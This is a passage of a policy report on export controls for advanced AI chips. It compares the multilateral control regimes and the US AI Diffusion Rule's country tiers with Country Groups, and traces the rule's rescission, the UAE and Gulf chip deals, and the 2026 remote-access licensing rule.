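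Wassenaar's rule is weaker still. Members report certain refusals of dual-use goods to buyers outside the group, generally every six months, but under the founding document these notices do not oblige other members to refuse similar sales. If Wassenaar alone had listed the converters, Japan could have licensed them without first consulting Germany. Wassenaar is the regime closest in subject matter to AI chips, but a Wassenaar listing alone would not have stopped a buyer refused in one member country from trying the next.

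### What a member gains

Members help write the control lists, and each can block a change that would hurt its own industry. They also receive information that governments seldom publish, such as which buyers other members have turned down and how smugglers operate. MTCR partners cooperate to stop particular shipments.

The MTCR's partners have agreed that membership gives "no entitlement to obtain technology from another Partner and no obligation to supply it", and their guidelines do not distinguish between exports to partners and to anyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no mechanism for limiting supply, so it could not impose a quota. The exporting government decides how much of a listed item to license to any country, member or not, and can refuse to license any.

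Some governments favour regime members in their own export rules, as the United States does in some of its Country Groups, but membership may not be enough. For example, the EU has a standing authorisation that lets exporters send many dual-use goods without an individual licence to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea is not on the list, although it belongs to all four regimes.

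### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

Russia, a founding member, can veto any change to the Wassenaar lists. It has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU updates dual-use control list* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who opposed what, and much of the evidence comes from governments hostile to Russia. But *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto.

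The regime still functions. In December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its members agreed new controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of submarine motor. Since then the changes have become smaller. The European Commission attributed the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

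Many of the recent changes loosen controls. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes what the regimes' latest decisions meant for European exporters. The general power threshold for one class of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the threshold for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The Australia Group, which Russia does not belong to, tightened a control relevant to biological weapons by lowering the threshold for automated machines that build DNA chains from 1,500 bases to 500.

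In other regimes the deadlock is over procedure. The MTCR held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met but could not agree on a public statement or, at first, on a chair for 2026. Its members eventually agreed that Argentina would chair the group until the end of 2026.

Removing Russia from Wassenaar would require Russia's vote. According to an analysis reported by the trade journal WorldECR (2024), Russia will neither vote for its own removal nor leave, because membership gives it international status and a veto over proposals that could harm Russia. Wassenaar scheduled its next plenary for December 2026.

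Even if Russia had left, Wassenaar would not have suited the American chip controls. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS point out in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, since additions usually happen only once a year. Nvidia needed far less time to design the A800 and H800 around the 2022 thresholds. Wassenaar's founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which a licence requirement aimed at China or a list of Tier 3 countries would contradict.

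### Controls outside the regimes

Governments that could not get Wassenaar to agree to a control began to adopt it in parallel. Export control specialists call this a plurilateral control, and diplomats have nicknamed the approach "Wassenaar minus one". Each government still passes its own laws, but has no common list to copy. None needs another's consent, so those that agree can act without the rest.

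Chipmaking equipment was the first big case. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, but companies in other countries also made the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and Japan has several large equipment makers. The United States reportedly reached an agreement with both governments. In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law, and the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement under an article of EU law that allows national controls on public security grounds.

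Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese buyers stockpiled equipment in the meantime. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. These totals include equipment that nobody planned to control, so stockpiling may not explain the whole increase.

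The Dutch and Japanese controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official for export controls, told the US Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, although American citizens could no longer do so. He said it would not include a blacklist of buyers or restrict supplies to Chinese companies that made chipmaking equipment. Japan did not apply a presumption of denial either. Exports of the same listed machine could therefore be nearly banned in one country and subject to an ordinary licence review in another.

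In September 2024 BIS introduced worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment, the technology for a new type of transistor, and certain metal 3D printing equipment. Britain, France, Canada and others already controlled some of these goods. BIS rewarded countries that had adopted equivalent controls with a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, which let American companies ship an item to those countries without applying for a licence. BIS publishes a table showing which countries qualify for which items.

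The Bangladeshi research institute CFISS called this exception BIS's first step towards recognising ad hoc agreements with like-minded countries, and a possible basis for a new multilateral approach. The exception differs from regime membership because a government that adopts the control gets easier access to the goods. It also differs from Tier 1 because a government could see which control it had to adopt, whereas BIS published no such route into Tier 1. The United States still decides whether a foreign control is equivalent, but that is a narrower question than whether a country is a trustworthy place for AI.

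The exception did not extend to AI chips. BIS dealt with those four months later in the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What allies have the legal power to control

A plurilateral control needs partners whose laws allow it. Allen and Goldston examined the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and found that all the governments apart from the EU itself could require licences for goods that no regime had listed, including AI chips. Their other powers were much weaker than those of the United States:

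| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| License goods that no regime has listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions law | Yes, but more narrowly |
| Restrict unlisted goods according to their use | Yes, including for advanced chipmaking | Mainly for weapons and military uses | For weapons and military uses |
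| Restrict citizens' services abroad | Yes, including for advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Control goods made abroad with national technology | Yes | No | No |

Some of these governments can achieve the same ends through other laws. South Korea has used an act on industrial secrets to keep companies from transferring chip technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens and firms from supporting the Chinese chip industry.

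An export control can fail altogether if the country imposing it has no power over production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. If Japan controlled an AI chip today, a Japanese company could in principle avoid the control by making the chip at a foreign subsidiary.

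Allen and Goldston think missing powers are only part of the explanation. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their 2023 controls under laws they already had, so they could have acted sooner. The two analysts consider it debatable whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will held them back. The United States has sometimes responded to such hesitation by acting alone. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, and left open an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

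### The EU's own list

When Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025, the European Union could not require its members to control chip technology that Wassenaar had not listed. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden had adopted national lists, which differed in wording and coverage. EU law allows but does not require a member state to apply an entry from another's list, and the Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists for this purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

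The Commission may change the common EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the regimes or by treaty. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all made such commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items that the Arrangement itself had not listed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) then made these controls law in all 27 countries, including Cyprus, which is not a Wassenaar member.

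The 2025 list included quantum computers and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. A further update, published on 19 November 2026, the day the United States formally rescinded the tiers, added data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. This is the same density threshold that BIS uses. The effect is clearest for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, which has a TPP of 4,992 on a chip of 826 square millimetres:

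4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0

The A100 was below the EU's 2025 threshold but falls within the 2026 one. The United States has restricted its sale to China since October 2022. The EU and US controls still differ slightly, because BIS's strictest category also covers chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 6,000 at lower densities.

Norway is outside the EU but normally copies the EU list, and Mondaq expected it to adopt the new entries too. Europe therefore has a definition of an advanced AI chip close to the American one, adopted without a regime decision and with no country tiers or quantity limits attached. An exporter needs a licence to send such a chip outside the EU unless a general authorisation applies. National authorities grant the licences, so Dutch and Italian officials could reach different decisions about the same buyer.

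## How far the tiers matched regime membership

Nearly every Tier 1 country belonged to all four export control regimes, but so did a dozen countries in Tier 2. The table below sorts countries by tier and the number of regimes they belong to. It counts every member, including those BIS leaves out of its own lists, but omits the United States, which belongs to all four.

| Regimes | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
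|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 17: every Tier 1 country except Taiwan | 12: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 12: Croatia, Estonia, Iceland, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa | 1: Russia |
| Two | 0 | 2: Brazil, Cyprus | 0 |
| One | 0 | 2: Kazakhstan, Serbia | 2: Belarus, China |
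| None | 1: Taiwan | More than 120, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | 21, including Iran, North Korea and Macau |

If BIS had used membership of all four regimes as its test, Tier 1 would have had 29 countries instead of 18, and Taiwan would not have been among them.

The tiers would match regime membership even less closely if the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) were not deadlocked over new members. Eight EU countries, including Romania and the three Baltic states, belong to every regime except the MTCR and are waiting to join it. If they joined, Tier 2 would have 20 countries in all four regimes, while Tier 1 would still have 17. The rule also split the EU, placing 10 members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2, although all 27 apply the same EU control list.

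Tier 3 followed the US arms embargo list, regardless of regime membership. It included Belarus, China and Russia, which all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia also belongs to the MTCR and Wassenaar.

### Country Groups A:1 to A:6

The United States already sorted countries by trust before the AI Diffusion Rule. Country Group A in the EAR has six parts. Four each list the members of a regime, with some missing, and the other two list countries for which the United States chose to make licensing easier.

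| Group | What it records | Members that BIS leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Wassenaar Arrangement | Malta, Russia, Ukraine |
| A:2 | Missile Technology Control Regime | Russia |
| A:3 | Australia Group | None |
| A:4 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Belarus, China, Russia |
| A:5 | The most favoured partners | Not a regime |
| A:6 | A smaller group with more limited privileges, including Israel, Singapore and Taiwan | Not a regime |

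The current table from the Bureau of Industry and Security also marks Iceland as a Wassenaar state, but the bureau's list of Wassenaar members in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743* omits Iceland. So even the groups that are supposed to match regime membership do not match it exactly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sometimes eased licensing on the basis of regime membership. After Wassenaar's 2014 plenary, it dropped some licence requirements for Argentina and South Africa to bring them into line with other countries in Country Group A:1. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments; Correction* cited a low risk of diversion and noted that both countries were in Wassenaar but not in NATO.

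The main licence exception for countries in Groups A:5 and A:6 is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 740*. For A:5 countries, STA covers goods that BIS controls for any of six reasons, including national security, regional stability and nuclear non-proliferation. For A:6 countries, it covers only the less sensitive goods that BIS controls for national security alone. If BIS controlled a thermal camera for both national security and regional stability, an exporter could send it to Poland, in A:5, under STA, but would need a licence or another exception to send it to Singapore, in A:6. Before any shipment under STA, the buyer must sign a statement accepting the conditions.

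The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) licence exception does not cover advanced AI chips, but its two country groups, A:5 and A:6, still affected chip exports because the October 2023 controls exempted countries in those groups. Israel is in D:4, the group for missile concerns, and chip exports to it would have needed licences if it had not also been in A:6.

Group A:5 followed regime membership much more closely than Tier 1 did. When BIS published the tiers, all 37 countries in A:5 belonged to at least three regimes. Only five other foreign countries belonged to that many: Malta, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Ukraine. BIS could have used A:5 as its top tier for chips, but it put 17 of the 37 countries in Tier 1, along with Taiwan from A:6, and the other 20 in Tier 2.

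One day after the tiers appeared, BIS used the older country groups in a companion rule on chip factories that might make an advanced chip for a customer who had misdescribed it. Perkins Coie explains that BIS gave provisional trust to chip designers in Taiwan or in any A:1 or A:5 country, unless they had a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Polish chip designer could therefore qualify because of its location, even though a Polish data-centre company faced the Tier 2 cap. BIS had to name Taiwan separately because Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, does not belong to the regimes.

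### Taiwan, Poland and other hard cases

The following six cases show how far the tiers departed from both membership and the older American groups:

| Country | Regimes | Country Group | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | None | A:6 | 1 |
| Poland | All four | A:5 | 2 |
| India | All except the Nuclear Suppliers Group | A:5 | 2 |
| Israel | None | A:6 | 2 |
| Singapore | None | A:6 | 2 |
| Russia | All except the Australia Group | All five D groups | 3 |

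Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China could block it from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its absence from the regimes is a poor guide to its export controls. Taiwan already copies the regimes' lists and so does much of what a member does. However, BIS has not treated it as an ordinary ally, since Taiwan is also in Country Group D:3, which covers chemical and biological concerns.

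Like Taiwan, Israel and Singapore belonged to none of the regimes and were in Country Group A:6. Both also base their control lists largely on those of the regimes. Yet of the three, BIS put only Taiwan in Tier 1. The tiers tightened controls on Israel and Singapore, where a local company with no Chinese parent could previously buy any number of AI chips without a licence.

Poland belongs to NATO, the EU and every export control regime, and American companies can send it many military goods under License Exception STA. Under the Diffusion Rule, Polish companies would still have faced the same cap as Yemeni ones.

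The only regime India has not joined is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has little to do with chips. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has turned India down each time because India is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. BIS still moved India from A:6 to A:5 in 2018, when India had just joined the other three regimes and Washington had named it a Major Defense Partner. Seven years later, the Diffusion Rule put India in the same tier as countries that had none of these ties.

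Russia belongs to the same three regimes as South Africa, which was in Tier 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped giving Russia credit for its memberships well before the tiers existed. It revised the groups for Russia and Yemen during a review of every Country Group. BIS's *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* described that review as a check that the groups reflected current national security and foreign policy.

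### The United Arab Emirates moves into A:5

On 10 July 2026, more than a year after announcing that it would not enforce the tiers, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5. This made the UAE the only country in the group that belongs to none of the four regimes. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) described A:5 as a more favourable tier that includes close allies such as Japan and South Korea.

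*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) also removed the country from D:3 and D:4. This made several licence exceptions available that the D groups had blocked. An American company can now use the exception for temporary exports to take a drone that BIS controls for missile reasons to a defence trade show in the UAE. BIS also lifted special restrictions on goods and American services for missile projects there. The licence requirements remain, so an exporter who does not qualify for an exception must still apply for a licence.

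AI chips got separate treatment. BIS was still enforcing its chip licence requirement in the October 2023 form, which exempts countries in A:5. The UAE's move would have freed its local companies from the requirement altogether. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a list of approved recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
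| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, with favourable review | No |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds the company to the list | Only if BIS adds the company to the list |

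The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. An unlisted dealer may handle the chips as long as the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Approved recipients are still subject to BIS's separate controls on dangerous uses and users.

G42 and Core42 are on the list for only 270 days, but they can keep their place by becoming "U.S. companies" or by applying to BIS. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, so an Emirati company would have to become a U.S. company to keep a privilege in its own country without a new application.

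Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The procedure does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record and American national security and foreign policy interests. The National Law Review called the process undefined, because BIS had given no guidance on what an application should contain.

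BIS widened the UAE's access to licence exceptions, but only companies it has approved by name can use the new exceptions for the most sensitive goods, according to the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). Press reports that the UAE had gained licence-free access to American technology therefore overstated the change. BIS expected only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which would save 25 hours of paperwork. That estimate is a poor guide to the number of chips involved, since a single licence can cover thousands of them.

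Mondaq notes that BIS rewrote the licence requirement itself only for a less powerful class of controlled chips. For the strongest chips, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, and BIS exempted approved recipients only by saying in the preamble that it would not enforce the requirement against them.

BIS gave mostly political and economic reasons. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and Emirati help during a recent American military operation, Epic Fury. It put Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion and called the UAE the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East. The two governments had also agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI and chips.

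BIS also described the UAE as a regional leader in strategic trade controls. It said it has an export control officer in the country and works with the authorities there to stop smugglers from using the UAE's ports and airports. It did not mention regime membership, which the UAE lacks. BIS did not trust Emirati controls enough to let every company in the country buy chips freely, as companies in the rest of A:5 could.

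### Did enforcement or alliances decide the tiers?

The tiers might have reflected how well each country could stop chips from reaching China, which was one of the two criteria BIS gave for Tier 1. This fits the exclusion from Tier 1 of Singapore and the UAE, since officials thought chips were leaking through both. The UAE's ports and airlines connect it to much of the world.

Enforcement is a less convincing explanation for Taiwan's tier. The companion rule shows that BIS worried about factories, many of them Taiwanese, making advanced chips for customers who hid what they were ordering. BIS responded by vetting the chip designers, but still gave Taiwanese buyers unlimited access.

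Enforcement concerns also do not seem to explain why BIS put 20 countries from A:5 in Tier 2, since it already trusted them with military and nuclear-related goods under STA. The best defence is that AI chips pose a different problem. Military goods often go to a government, which American officials can ask about a missing item, whereas a private data-centre company can go bankrupt or sell thousands of identical chips to strangers. Good controls on aircraft parts might not prevent that. But the argument applies equally to private companies in Belgium, which was in Tier 1, and Austria, which was in Tier 2. BIS offered no evidence that Austria would handle them worse, and both countries apply the same EU law, although each enforces it through its own authorities.

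Alternatively, BIS may have chosen the countries that mattered most to American alliances and the supply of chips. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described the aim as keeping the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in "the United States and closely allied countries". CSIS sorted Tier 1 into Five Eyes intelligence partners, close Western or NATO allies, and leading countries in the chip industry.

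This explains why Taiwan, which makes the chips, was treated differently from Israel and Singapore. It also explains the placement of New Zealand, which has no important chip industry but belongs to the Five Eyes. But it fits most of NATO poorly. Of the 31 members other than the United States, 12 were in Tier 1 and 19 in Tier 2, including Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American policy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

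Ireland's place in Tier 1 is also hard to explain. CSIS lists it among the close Western and NATO allies, but it is neutral and outside NATO. CSIS suggested neutrality as a reason for Switzerland's place in Tier 2, but Ireland's case shows that neutrality alone cannot have been decisive. Ireland's large American data centres and major Intel chip factory might have made the difference. But Israel was in Tier 2 despite having an Intel factory and a close military relationship with Washington, and so was Singapore, which has a substantial chip industry.

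CSIS combined the two explanations, treating enforcement as a second filter on a list of allies and chip producers. This covers more cases than either explanation alone and is probably closest to what happened. It is also very hard to test, because BIS published no assessment of any country's enforcement, so outsiders can attribute any surprising omission to a failed assessment.

BIS's other criterion, an environment in which companies would put advanced AI to use, does not explain the choice of Tier 1 countries either. Poland should have ranked above Belgium, Sweden and New Zealand if the criterion meant a large economy, and Israel had a stronger claim than several Tier 1 countries if it meant having companies that were already building advanced models.

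The placement of Spain in Tier 1 and Portugal in Tier 2 is perhaps the hardest difference to explain. Both countries belong to NATO, the EU, all four regimes and Country Group A:5. Portugal was a founding member of NATO, 33 years before Spain joined, and neither country is central to the supply of advanced chips.

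## How the tiers were withdrawn and what has sorted countries since

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

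The diplomatic complaint was fair for countries like Poland and Malaysia, where local companies had been able to buy AI chips without a licence. It was weaker for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the low-volume exception would have loosened existing controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would formalise the rescission in a regulation and issue a replacement rule, but gave no date for either. Kessler described a strategy of sharing American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries", but BIS did not name them or explain how it would choose them.

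### The guidance of May 2025

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. They were not regulations, but the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that they could still create licence requirements. Some export controls apply only if the seller knows about a forbidden use, and a company that has read an official warning can hardly say it didn't know.

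The first document concerned training AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An exporter might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to Americans who provided services for such training. The restriction depended on what the model was for, so a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad for ordinary commercial work.

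In the second document, BIS listed warning signs of diversion, such as a buyer giving a residential address for a large order or a cloud provider being unable to confirm that its customers were based outside China. BIS also advised sellers to check that a data centre had the infrastructure to run the servers it was ordering.

The third document was a warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS presumed that Huawei had obtained them in violation of American export controls, so a company that bought or used them would risk prosecution. BIS made an exception for taking a chip apart to study it.

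### Agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week. On the day of the BIS announcement, Nvidia and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The White House announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States.

Two days later, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help to operate. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would use the rest in their Emirati data centres.

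The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, including protections against diversion. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States had also asked governments for security assurances, but not for investment.

Even if all 500,000 chips had been H100s, one year's imports would have been ten times the UAE's country allocation for 2025 to 2027, and G42's 100,000 would have been twice the allocation. American companies' chips would not have counted towards the allocation, but each company would have had to stay within the 7 percent limit for a single Tier 2 country or the national limit.

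The first approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller than the headline figures. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each approval came to roughly:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000 TPP

This was about 133,000 H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times a Tier 2 country's entire allocation. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company with national validated status could not have held that many chips in one country until the second quarter of 2026. Saudi Arabia's crown prince raised his country's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion during a visit to Washington that week.

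### The draft of early 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning this kind of bargain into a general rule. According to press reports in March, a draft would have required licences for AI chips across most of the world, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Orders of up to about 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple review. For installations of about 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to take part, with security promises and investment in American AI.

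The department denied that it was reviving the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome, and said that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Gulf agreements. It was right about the tiers, since the reported thresholds depended on the size of a purchase and not on a list of favoured countries. But like the rule that BIS had stopped enforcing, the draft would have required licences across most of the world, with lighter treatment for small orders. BIS never issued the draft as a rule.

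### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months without a replacement. Companies knew that BIS would not enforce it, but the rule had also rearranged older controls, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear which of those changes were still valid.

The most serious doubt concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR had required a licence to sell them advanced chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into the worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6 in January 2025.

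The move made sense as long as every shipment needed a licence. But once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had to decide whether the older requirement had also lapsed.

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous paper began circulating in Washington with the claim that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that exporters still needed a licence for these buyers. According to the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), BIS's position was that it had suspended only the new requirements based on destination, and that the 2023 requirement had never stopped applying.

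Trump administration officials did not all accept this account. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had opened a gap and whether companies had used it. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, but Beijing criticised it.

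Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries in that year. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) quotes one unnamed industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, "at scale". Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring a licence for such sales. But distributors and server makers resell Nvidia's chips, and the letter may not have covered them.

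BIS did not try to recover any chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026), data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". BIS had taken a year to state clearly which of its controls were in force, and it could not easily undo the sales made in the meantime.

McGuire pointed to a second gap, which the guidance did not close. The suspension had also removed a requirement for chip manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make extra checks that a customer was not a front for a Chinese company.

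### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. It is an interim final rule, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign that the government had been split over whether to issue the rule.

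The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

Reviewers decide applications for the five countries case by case. They consider the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS has no fixed limit on the number of chips it may license.

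Exporters need no licence if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but they must send BIS a monthly report identifying the parties, chips and quantities. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Japanese competitor needs one to do the same. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both companies could have applied for universal validated status.

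All five countries were in Tier 2, and membership of export control regimes had little to do with their selection. Brazil belongs to two regimes. The other four belong to none, but neither do more than a hundred countries that BIS did not list. BIS put Singapore on the new list despite its place in Country Group A:6, one of the two groups for which the United States chose to make licensing easier.

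The rule also formally replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the narrower October 2023 requirement, based on Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the presumptions are also largely those of 2023, with approval presumed for D:1 and D:4 countries and denial presumed for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, except for some less powerful chips. In the UAE, companies that BIS has not approved by name still need a licence, but applications also start with a presumption of approval.

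BIS put countries in D:1 because of national security concerns, yet an application to send chips there starts with a presumption of approval, while an application for Singapore starts with no presumption. This is probably because the D groups date from before the AI boom, whereas the five new countries reflect recent worries about chips reaching China.

### Computing power rented by Chinese companies

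The second main part of the rule covers renting chips. Before November 2026, BIS mostly regulated who received chips, not who used them over the internet. It had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy.

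The new control applies to data centres in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. The threshold works out at:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

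Press reports usually round this to 750. At full theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, a Chinese company could have rented much more computing power from a validated provider, as long as it did not train a model above the threshold. With one exception, the new control applies regardless of how the customer uses the computing power.

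WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception was more than twice as large as the new threshold, which it expects to affect more companies. The comparison needs care because the older figure limited what an ordinary Tier 2 company could buy in a year, and Chinese companies could not use the exception at all.

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two such sites. It also counts indirect access. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre can still need a licence.

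The control also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence even if it had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt. An American operator in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence, but needs one before renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

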